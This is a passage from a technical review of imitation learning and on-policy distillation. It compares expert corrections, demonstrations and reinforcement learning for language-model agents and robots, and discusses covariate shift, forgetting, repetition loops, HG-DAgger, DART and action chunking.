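The second and fourth rows compare corrections with demonstrations at nearly the same number of runs. Replacing about half of the demonstrations with corrected runs helped the model solve 23 more of the 500 tasks. An earlier model trained on about 5,000 demonstrations had a reported score of 40.2%, which would match the best result here, but it scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it in their set-up.

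Data from the learner's own states was useful only with the expert's responses to those states. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on its own successful runs, with no expert involved, made it much worse. Training it on its own turns in the corrected runs, as well as the expert's, lowered the score from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost back to where it started.

The team also compared early and late handovers. Models trained on runs in which the expert took over within the first six turns solved 31.0% of the tasks, while those trained on runs in which it took over between turns 16 and 30 solved 32.6%. The difference is 8 tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

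### When the learner and expert take turns

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to DAgger. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the learner or the expert acts, and the learner trains on the expert's choice either way. Since this requires only the expert's text, the expert can be a commercial model whose token probabilities aren't available.

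The expert was a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, and the learners had 4 billion and 8 billion. The team compared several ways of training them on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, because the other 34 would not run on their system:

| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
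| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Learner and expert take turns | **27.3%** | **29.8%** |

These scores compare training recipes on small models and do not measure what the best agents can do. Taking turns beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points (18 tasks) with one learner and 3.6 points (17 tasks) with the other. Margins of this size could partly be luck, but they were similar for both learners, and taking turns also came first on 100 tasks from another benchmark.

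The comparison with demonstrations needs some care because the methods used different amounts of data and filtered it differently. The team kept only 684 demonstrations, all of which had passed the tests, while the other methods could use up to 512 runs in each of five rounds and required only that the agent submit something. A separate comparison used equal sample sizes, with the 4-billion-parameter model and 100 SWE-bench tasks. Taking turns reached 26%, while training on demonstrations peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

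Li, Qiang and colleagues also used reverse KL to measure how much the learner's choices differed from the expert's in states the learner reached by itself. This measure is similar to the error rate in DAgger's theorem. With demonstrations, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126. When the learner and expert took turns, it stayed near 0.10. So further training on demonstrations made the learner less like the expert in the states it reaches in use, as one would expect if covariate shift were the problem.

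However, the expert took every turn in the first round of this training, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the remaining three. In on-policy distillation, the learner took every turn and received scores instead of the expert's actions. The results don't show which of these two differences produced the extra 3.9 and 3.6 points.

### When the expert misjudges unfamiliar text

DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert gives good advice in every state the learner reaches. But when the expert is a language model, the learner's text may be unfamiliar to it too. Sinha and colleagues found that wrong answers in the context make many models more likely to err, and this may be true of the expert as well.

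In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had the expert finish mathematics solutions that learners had started. They took learners' attempts that ran to more than 16,000 tokens and cut them off at various points. The expert's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the learner's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. If the expert can't rescue a solution, its scores for the next tokens are unlikely to be useful.

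Another possible explanation is that a solution on the right track needs less correction as it nears its end. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) therefore looked at correct and incorrect attempts separately. On incorrect attempts, the expert's chance of reaching the right answer still fell markedly as the learner's text got longer.

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) reports that after a wrong step, the expert assigns some probability to tokens that turn back towards a correct solution and some to tokens that continue the mistaken one, because they fit the text so far. The learner then gets some credit for continuing the mistake. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a capable learner trained only on problems it had failed. Its divergence from the expert shrank, but its accuracy on new problems also fell. Training on the reference solutions didn't solve this, so the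 wrong text may not have been the only cause.

Long responses can also make training unstable. Li, Zuo and colleagues got their best results when they limited responses to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training eventually broke down. At 15,000, the learner's choices became erratic first near the end of its responses, then progressively earlier.

Most of the remedies reduce how much of the learner's text the expert has to judge:

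- *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains on the whole response if the answer is right, but only on the early part if it is wrong.
- *Pass the Baton* (2026) mentions methods that cut every response at a fixed length, have the expert rewrite the learner's attempt, or mix tokens from the two models.
- *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) has the expert take some of an agent's turns at first and gradually hand all of them to the learner. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the expert had found the learner's text less and less likely as a run went on, and longer training didn't help.

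Two other methods check the expert's advice before using it. The AllSpark Team's *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) first tests whether the expert is reliable on each prompt. This beat ordinary on-policy distillation in all six comparisons within a single field, with learners of 4 billion and 35 billion parameters. For agents, *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether advice at a decision improves what the learner does next, and concentrates training on the decisions where it does. AggreVaTe instead scored an action by how well the expert could continue from it.

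### When the learner is too weak or too different

Corrections also help little when the learner's attempts contain nothing useful to correct. An agent that can't find the right file never gets as far as writing a fix, so the expert can't show it how to improve one. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4-billion-parameter learner in the turn-taking study solved 13% of the 100 SWE-bench tasks with on-policy distillation and 20% with turn-taking.

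The usual solution is to begin with demonstrations. Li, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 200,000 of the expert's responses before starting on-policy distillation, and this model did better throughout training than one that skipped the fine-tuning. The second model received no other training in its place, so some of the improvement may come from more data. Thinking Machines also began with demonstrations, and explains that they can teach a learner to use new tokens, while reverse KL mainly selects among tokens the learner already uses.

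Yu and colleagues found that their learner assigned a median probability of about 1 in 5,000 to the tokens that the expert favoured and the learner underused. Training the learner directly on the expert's preferred tokens raised its average score on mathematics tests from 6.9% to 18.3%. This change brings the method closer to DAgger, because the learner no longer has to discover the expert's choice by chance.

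A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues compared two experts for teaching the same 1.5-billion-parameter learner. One was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the other was the learner itself after further reinforcement learning. The larger expert scored slightly higher on the tests, but the learner gained nothing from it. With the smaller expert, the learner closed more than 80% of the gap between its own score and that expert's.

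They then made the smaller expert the learner. When it trained with its earlier version as the expert, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. When it trained with the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell back to about the same level, even though that model had scored slightly higher than the learner. The learner seems to have copied how the expert reasons, whether or not this improved its answers. The team concludes that an expert must reason similarly enough for the learner to follow and have abilities the learner hasn't already acquired. Specialists trained from the learner's base model meet both conditions, which may help explain their popularity in 2026.

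### When the learner and expert agree on nonsense

The reverse KL divergence can be low even when the learner writes bad text, because an expert can assign high probability to a bad continuation if the text before it is bad enough. Thinking Machines calls the score "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the expert assigns high probability to the learner's behaviour. But a learner that has written the same sentence sixteen times will probably write it again, and an expert given those sixteen copies will also predict another. The two models then agree almost perfectly, so the learner gets no signal to stop.

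Yu and colleagues found that the share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. In some mathematics answers, the learner wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Sixteen repetitions in the context reduced the divergence between the learner and the expert by a factor of 63. When the expert had to continue from one of the learner's loops, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases.

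In an example from *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the learner reached a valid answer but kept reasoning and got stuck repeating words such as "wait". The expert still gave these tokens high probabilities. Lauffer and colleagues found loops even in software runs that passed all the tests. When they left such runs in the training data, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%, although the runs made up less than 4% of the data.

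Some versions of the method also reward length by accident. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines training on the average score per token. Suppose a wrong answer of 100 tokens has an average score of −0.5. If the learner adds 900 tokens to which both models assign equal probability, the average rises to −0.05, though the answer is no better. Averaging can also reward the learner for stopping too early when its response has scored well so far, since further tokens could lower the average.

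*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces some overlong responses to a mismatch between the tokens the learner and expert use to mark the end of a response. The expert gives the learner's end token a low probability, so training makes the learner less likely to stop. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports longer and more repetitive responses even in a 35-billion-parameter model. It proposes leaving special tokens out of the scoring and penalising the learner for moving too far from its original behaviour.

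Yu and colleagues propose concentrating training on the positions where the two models disagree. Training only on the 60% of positions with the closest agreement barely changed the learner's score, from 6.9% to 7.2%, while training on the 20% with the most disagreement raised it to 14.6%. Their full method also limits the penalty for tokens to which the expert gives almost no probability and trains directly on the expert's preferred tokens. It raised the score to 20.2% and shortened the average response from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. Most of the score improvement came from training on the preferred tokens, which alone raised the score to 18.3%.

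## Why training on a model's own outputs helps

In tests on software tasks, correcting a model's own attempts often helped more than giving it new demonstrations. Covariate shift would explain this, but training on a model's own outputs also changes other things, and a better score doesn't show which change mattered. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

The coverage explanation, which is the one behind DAgger, is that the learner practises in the states it will reach in use. If this is right, the gain should grow with the number of steps in a task and disappear when there is only one. The verification explanation is that judging an answer is often easier to learn than producing one, and training on the model's own outputs takes advantage of this. The gain should then disappear wherever judging an answer is as hard as producing one, however long the task. The third explanation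 is that a model trained on its own outputs changes less and so keeps more of its old abilities. This should happen even in one-step tasks, but it concerns what the model forgets rather than how well it learns the new task.

### Coverage, and how fresh the attempts need to be

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) applies the coverage argument, with its quadratic worst case, to students that train only on their teacher's text.

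*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2026) tests how much this matters by varying how old the learner's attempts are. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the learner keeps writing new responses as it changes. In the paper's variant, Semi-OPD, the learner writes one response per prompt before training begins, and training reuses those responses throughout. Both methods use the same prompts, expert and loss.

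Responses from an earlier version of the learner led to higher accuracy on competition mathematics than new ones for 14 of 17 pairs of learner and expert, by as much as 13.6 percentage points. This suggests that coverage isn't all that matters, since it should favor new responses, which come from the current learner. The old responses also worked better than responses written by the expert in both pairs where the team compared the two, so the learner's own text helped even when it was out of date.

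The exceptions were mostly pairs in which the learner and expert already favoured similar tokens. In ordinary on-policy distillation, allowing longer responses lowered accuracy for a poorly matched pair but helped a better-matched one. This fits the earlier finding that an expert's advice gets worse as the learner's text becomes less familiar to it. The gain from coverage should therefore grow with response length only while the expert can still judge what the learner writes.

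Other kinds of training need fresher data. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly. The model kept its accuracy when its training responses were continually renewed, but lost much of it when they stayed fixed. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that renewing the data periodically worked about as well as renewing it constantly, and both worked much better than never renewing it.

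### When judging is easier than doing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from a puzzle about training on human preferences. Bagnell is again one of the authors. Suppose people have compared pairs of summaries and marked the better one in each. A developer can use these comparisons in two ways:

- Offline training adjusts the model directly, making the preferred summaries more likely relative to the others. A common method for this is DPO (Direct Preference Optimization).
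- Online training first uses the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores summaries. The language model then writes new summaries and learns from their scores.

The online route usually works better, although it uses no further human judgements. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the original comparisons, so its scores for new summaries can't add any. Swamy and colleagues proved that both routes lead to the same result if optimisation is perfect and the reward model can represent exactly the same preferences as the language model.

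They then compared the routes on a standard summarisation task, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. When GPT-4o judged the results, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed about the same as the number of human comparisons varied. The team tested several possible reasons:

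| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Use the same number of steps | The gap remained |
| It keeps the model closer to its starting point | Use the same penalty for moving away | The gap remained |
| Extra examples make a good policy easier to find | Nearly triple the number of prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Use summaries from a single model only | Online training still improved the offline model |
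| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar summaries | Test them on familiar and unfamiliar ones | They did better on both, so the cause must lie elsewhere |

The explanation that survived is the *generation-verification gap*, meaning that a good judge can be simpler than a good policy. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. A simpler judge takes fewer examples to learn. Online training first finds a simple judge, then looks for a policy that the judge scores highly. This rules out many policies that would also fit the comparisons.

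In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best summaries almost as well as one of equal size. Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove online training's advantage. First they shortened the summaries to two words, so that writing one was barely harder than judging it. Online training then improved the win rate by only about 1 point. Next they used longer summaries but scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a reference summary in the same order. A judge for this score has to know the reference text, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. Online training gave no improvement, although further offline training still raised the score slightly.

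The two-word result doesn't distinguish the verification explanation from the coverage explanation, because a two-word summary also leaves almost no time for errors to build up. The ROUGE-L result is better evidence, since those summaries were long enough for coverage to matter. But the reward model may have been bad at predicting the matching words, and DAgger wouldn't work with an expert that gave bad advice either.

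The argument about information also has a limited scope. When DAgger queries an expert about a new state, the answer can contain information that was in none of the demonstrations. An expert model's score for a student's response can also add information, as can the results of running a coding agent's tests. The generation-verification gap therefore explains gains from a learned judge much better than gains from on-policy distillation, which has no learned judge.

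Swamy and colleagues also doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains much of the benefit for language models, because these models can't delete a token once they have written it. This argument is less convincing for a model that can write "wait, that's wrong" and continue, or for an agent that can edit a file again.

### Small changes and forgetting

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this effect in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They measured how far training had moved a model with the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π:

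E_x [ Σ_y π₀(y | x) log ( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt from the *new* task, y is a response, and E_x is the average over prompts. The divergence is large when the trained model has almost stopped giving responses that used to be common.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The two trained models below are both right 99% of the time, but the one that copied an expert who always answers B has moved much further:

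| | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After copying the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 50% | 62% | 1% |
| B (correct) | 30% | 37% | 98% |
| C (wrong) | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL from the original | 0 | 0.43 | 2.20 |

Reinforcement learning rewards whichever correct answers the model already gives, so it doesn't push the model away from A. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, it converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. They measured closeness by the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀).

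They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model, to pick up a can in simulation and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. For both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, they trained many versions with different settings and compared the versions that best combined new and old skills. With reinforcement learning, old skills hardly changed as the new one improved, even though the reward depended only on success or failure and included no penalty for moving away from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

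To look for the cause, the team used a network small enough to train many times. Its old task was to recognise items of clothing, and its new task was to label a picture of a digit with any digit of the same parity, so 2 was a correct label for an 8. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for at most 58%. For the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

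The team also used the digit task to test the explanation directly. They worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original behaviour and used those as demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning then caused *less* forgetting than reinforcement learning. Off-policy data is therefore not harmful if fitting it requires only a small change in behaviour. Each picture needs only one label, so this result can't come from errors that build up over many steps.

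### Isolating on-policy data

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning both in training on the model's own answers and in penalising bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that penalised bad answers but took all its examples from other sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

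Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, first published in 2025, came to the same conclusion with more models. They trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number game Countdown, then measured the average loss on other tasks, including safety tests. The demonstrations came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement:

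| Model and new task | Demonstrations: gain | Demonstrations: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

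The reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm without the usual adjustment of rewards learned less but still forgot little. This left training on the model's own outputs as the main cause of the low forgetting.

The data also had to be reasonably fresh. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers it had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, forgetting was mild or absent, even with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues found that old responses worked well for learning mathematics, but they didn't measure forgetting, and their model learned from an expert's scores instead of copying its own answers.

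Severe forgetting after training on a model's own old answers is hard to reconcile with the small-changes explanation. In theory, a model's own correct answers are the closest possible target, but these models moved much further from their starting point than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. This is possibly because repeated training on a few fixed answers per prompt pushed the model towards those exact answers.

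The link between KL divergence and forgetting was also weaker here, with a correlation of 0.52. After training on general knowledge, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points when it copied its own old answers and 28.9 when it copied the larger model's, although copying the larger model moved it further from its starting point. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning preserved more old skills than fine-tuning despite a larger KL divergence.

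### When on-policy training forgets too

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the inconsistent link. They proved that the change in a model's behaviour on the old tasks limits how much it can forget. The change on the new task is a good substitute for that measure only if the tasks are similar. They also suspected that earlier studies had underestimated forgetting by using older benchmarks that might have been in the models' pre-training data. So they trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks, one after another, including navigation and reading financial charts.

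With GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Chen and Shenfeld also used, average accuracy fell from 59% just after the model learned each task to 48% at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 63% to 40%, so the model forgot about half as much with reinforcement learning.

The training signal matters as well as the source of the data. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information scores every token. Both methods train on the model's own responses. After training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, the self-distilled model scored 10% on tool use, down from 49% before training. The model trained with GRPO ended above its original score in every category.

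This still fits the idea that small changes preserve old skills, because self-distillation changed the model more. It also suggests that on-policy distillation may not resist forgetting the way reinforcement learning does, because it trains the learner towards the expert's behaviour, which may be far from anything the learner used to do.

Conversely, demonstrations do less harm when they resemble the learner's own outputs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. After fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on one set of science questions outside its training data.

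Robot models show a similar pattern. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained a large pre-trained robot model on one simulated task after another with reinforcement learning. Success on earlier tasks fell by at most 1 percentage point on average in three sets of tasks, and rose slightly in one. On-policy data was only part of the reason, because forgetting increased significantly when the team left out pre-training or changed all the weights instead of a small added set.

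Robots that learn by plain imitation can also avoid forgetting if they keep training on some old demonstrations. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two robot models trained only on demonstrations of each new task lost about 70 and 75 points on earlier tasks. They lost almost nothing when the training data also included a fifth of the demonstrations from each earlier task. A developer who still has the old data may therefore not need on-policy training to protect old skills.

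### Cases that separate the explanations

The table compares what the explanations predict about the advantage of on-policy training. A dash means that an explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Case | Coverage | Verification | Small changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a task with almost no horizon | No advantage | No advantage | – | About 1 point on two-word summaries |
| Keeping old skills while learning a one-step task | – | – | Less forgetting | Less forgetting on the digit task |
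| Long outputs, judging as hard as writing | Advantage, if the feedback is good | No advantage | – | None with ROUGE-L, but the feedback may have been poor |
| Demonstrations chosen to be close to the original model | – | – | No advantage in forgetting | Demonstrations forgot less than RL on the digit task |
| Long agent tasks, judging easier than doing | Large advantage | Large advantage | – | Corrections helped, but no test isolated the cause |
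| Long agent tasks, judging as hard as doing | Large advantage, if the feedback is good | No advantage | – | Not tested |
| Unlimited preference data | – | No advantage | – | Not tested |

These explanations are compatible, and each fits some results better than others. Small changes to the model best explain why reinforcement learning preserves old skills, though researchers still disagree about how to measure those changes. The generation-verification gap is the best-supported explanation for why a learned reward model helps on summaries. Coverage remains the most natural explanation for why on-policy distillation works, but the expert must be able to judge the learner's text.

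The biggest gap in the evidence concerns agents. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that require long-range planning, but they didn't test this, and the coverage explanation predicts it too. The agent studies that found an advantage for corrections don't show which explanation is right, because they didn't vary the length of the task while keeping the difficulty of judging constant. A better test would use long tasks in which judging a move is as hard as choosing it, with a reliable expert to supply the right move. If corrections on the learner's own attempts still helped more than an equal number of new demonstrations, the generation-verification gap could not be the reason.

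## Which differences between robots and text change the lessons

Roboticists developed their remedies for the problems of imitation learning under constraints that don't all apply to text. Their expert was usually a person, a crashed drone couldn't be returned to where it was a second earlier, and a steering command could be slightly off. None of these constraints applies to a model writing a single response if its expert is another model, but some apply to an agent that uses tools.

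| Property | Robot | Model writing one response | Agent with tools | Robotics lesson that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking the expert | High if the expert is a person | Low if the expert is a model | Low for scores, higher if the expert has to act | Correct the learner in its own states, now at far lower cost |
| Going back to an earlier state | Only in simulation | Always possible | Only if the developer can restore files and databases too | Compare several actions from the same state, as SEARN did |
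| Effect of an action on the state | Needs a trial or a simulator | Known exactly | Unknown until the tool runs | Agents, like robots, have to practise in an environment |
| Type of action | Usually continuous | Discrete | Discrete | Little of what depends on small physical errors |
| Breadth of prior training | Narrow until recently | Very broad | Very broad | Recovery may still need its own examples |
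| Undoing a mistake | Often impossible | Easy until someone acts on the text | Depends on the tool | Prevent irreversible actions during practice |

### Why people give bad labels

The pilot who labelled the drone's flights for DAgger turned too hard because he couldn't feel the effect of his commands. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that people depend on this feedback to steer well. They add that switching control at random between the expert and the learner can also cause trouble, because it makes the vehicle seem slow to respond. People adapt to the apparent delay, and the learner copies the adapted behaviour.

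Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, measured how well people label in hindsight. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then trained two versions of the robot. One version received 40 more demonstrations. For the other, the student watched half-speed videos of 40 attempts by the robot and used a mouse to mark what the robot should have done. The version trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and the version trained with corrections about 40%.

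Five of the students then tried to label recordings of their own demonstrations without controlling the robot, but they could not reliably reproduce the commands they had given. Their labels had a correlation of 0.60 with those commands for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it.

Bad labels may explain only part of the gap. The robot's failed attempts also put it in positions that required harder manoeuvres, such as backing up, and the corrected version made larger errors on held-out examples.

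HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, lets the person take over instead:

1. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations.
2. It then drives while a person watches.
3. When the person judges that the car is getting into danger, they take the wheel and keep it until the car is safe again.
4. Only the person's actions during these takeovers join the training data.
5. The learner retrains on all the data, and the process repeats from step 2.

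The person therefore has full control whenever their actions are being recorded. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All the learners started from the same 10,000 recorded actions, and each method then ran for five more rounds. In the test drives, the behaviour-cloned car had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger car had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger car did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little driving data for statistical significance. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had more control, and the researchers suspect that the human labels had got worse.

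An expert model doesn't have this difficulty with text. It calculates next-token probabilities from the preceding text in the same way whether the expert or the learner wrote it. So at each point in a response, it scores the learner's token with the same probabilities it would use to write its own. It needs no feedback from the learner's next move, and a single pass through the response scores every token. However, the learner's text may still make the expert's predictions less reliable.

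### Going back and trying again

A developer also knows exactly what a token does to a piece of text, because it simply joins the end. This makes the probability of a whole response easy to calculate. If the response has n tokens, it is

P(response | prompt) = π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_n | s_n)

*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows what changes when an agent takes M turns and receives an observation o, such as a tool's output, after each one:

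P(run | prompt) = [π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(a_n | s_n)] × [P(o₁ | …) · … · P(o_M | …)]

The second bracket describes the environment, and usually nobody knows its value. But if the learner and expert are compared on the same recorded run, it is identical for both and cancels:

log [P_expert(run) / P_learner(run)] = Σ log [π_expert(a_t | s_t) / π_learner(a_t | s_t)]

The right-hand side is the sum of the token scores used in on-policy distillation. An expert can therefore score an agent's run without knowing how the tools work. Even with the cancellation, someone has to run a different tool to find out what would have happened if the agent had called it. *TurnOPD* (2026) adds that an early action changes the later observations, and therefore the contexts in which the expert will have to give advice.

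Returning to an earlier state is equally simple for plain text. A developer can copy the first 200 tokens of a response and have the model continue from there as often as needed. SEARN's method of trying every possible action from the same state is awkward for a physical robot, but it becomes practical for text when limited to a small set of likely tokens.

An agent can start partway through a run only if its files and databases match the copied transcript. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) uses a training schedule that replays the opening turns of a successful run and then lets the learner finish. In a ten-turn run, the learner might first take only the last turn, then the last two, and so on. This works if the environment responds to the replayed actions as it did the first time.

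Roboticists can do something similar in simulation, where a robot is easier to rewind than a language agent working on a live website. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), by Teng, Xie and colleagues, a coding agent replaces the human corrector. It looks for the moment when a robot's attempt started to go wrong, and software restores the simulator to that moment. The agent then writes and tests a program that completes the task from there. Training on these repairs together with the robot's own successes raised its success rate on ten simulated tasks from 79.4% to 87.8%, compared with 81.4% from training on its own successes alone.

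### Noise injection

Pomerleau had decided against asking drivers to swerve on purpose, partly because the network would have learned to swerve. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by adding noise to the robot's movements while a person is demonstrating, so that the person has to correct for it. The training data contains the person's commands without the added noise, so the learner sees how to recover from errors without learning to make them.

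The noise should resemble the mistakes the learner will make. DART collects some demonstrations, trains a learner on them and measures how far the learner's commands differ from the person's. It then sets the direction and size of the noise to match those differences and collects more demonstrations.

Four people used DART to teach a robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per person, ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded 49% of the time and DART 79%. Doubling the target amount of noise lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because people couldn't handle the larger disturbances well. On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did about as well as DAgger without letting a poor learner control the robot. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies DAgger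 ran earned over 80% less than the expert.

Laskey and colleagues point out that noise does not help if the learner can match the expert perfectly and has enough data. Foster and colleagues found that plain copying works in this same easy case.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding even simple random noise during the expert's demonstrations can prevent the exponential growth in errors that is possible with continuous actions. The developer collects data only once, without running the learner. The proof assumes that the system is smooth and that the expert can recover from small pushes. It also requires some demonstrations without noise, because noisy runs drift away from the expert's normal path, and a learner trained only on them can keep an error that more data won't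 remove.

Simple noise performed badly in the DART experiments. But they used noise of one fixed, untuned size, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict.

The method works for a robot because the right correction changes smoothly with position. If a car is ten centimetres too far left, the right correction is close to the one for nine centimetres, so a few examples teach the learner about many nearby positions. Wrong tokens have no comparable order. Recovering from "7 × 8 = 54" may require recalculating a whole line, while a misspelled name may need no correction at all.

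DART's appendix includes a version for discrete actions. With probability ε, the software replaces the expert's action with a random one, and the best ε is the share of steps on which the learner and expert disagree. If a learner disagrees on 3% of tokens, the software would replace 3% of them. But random tokens mostly look like typing errors, while a language model's own mistakes tend to be plausible. A closer equivalent would be to insert a plausible error into a solution and have the expert write a new continuation from there, since keeping the old one would repeat the flaw in scheduled sampling.

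There is usually little reason to plant errors for single responses, because the learner can easily and safely produce its own. Planted errors seem more useful for agents that would be dangerous to run before they have learned to recover from mistakes.

### Acting without looking

Many robot policies now use *action chunking*, which means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out before checking the state again. Zhang and colleagues explain why ignoring new information can help by pointing to *open-loop stability*, the tendency of some systems to settle down after a disturbance without help from the controller.

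Suppose x measures how far a robot has strayed from its path, u is the learner's command, and the next value of x is 0.5x + u. If the learner did nothing, the error would halve at every step. The expert always stayed on the path, where the right command was zero, so the demonstrations included no examples of how to respond when x is not zero. The learner wrongly guesses u = 0.7x. If it checks x at every step, the error grows to 0.5x + 0.7x = 1.2x each time and reaches about 2.5 times its original size after five steps.

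Now suppose the learner plans five commands in advance, expecting the error to halve at each step. Starting from an error of 1, its commands are 0.7, 0.35, 0.175, 0.0875 and 0.04375. The actual error goes from 1 to 1.2, 0.95, 0.65, 0.41 and 0.25. The learner's rule is just as wrong as before, but its commands no longer respond to the actual error, so the system's own stability can reduce that error over the five steps.

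Zhang and colleagues proved that in stable systems, sufficiently long chunks of actions keep the robot's error when acting on its own within a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The required chunk length is usually modest. The robot has to carry out the whole chunk before replanning. Predicting many actions but replanning after the first doesn't give the same protection. In a difficult simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while the number of actions the model predicted mattered much less.

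Chunking can fail if the system is unstable. Robot arms are often stable because a low-level controller moves the arm to each requested position and corrects small deviations along the way.

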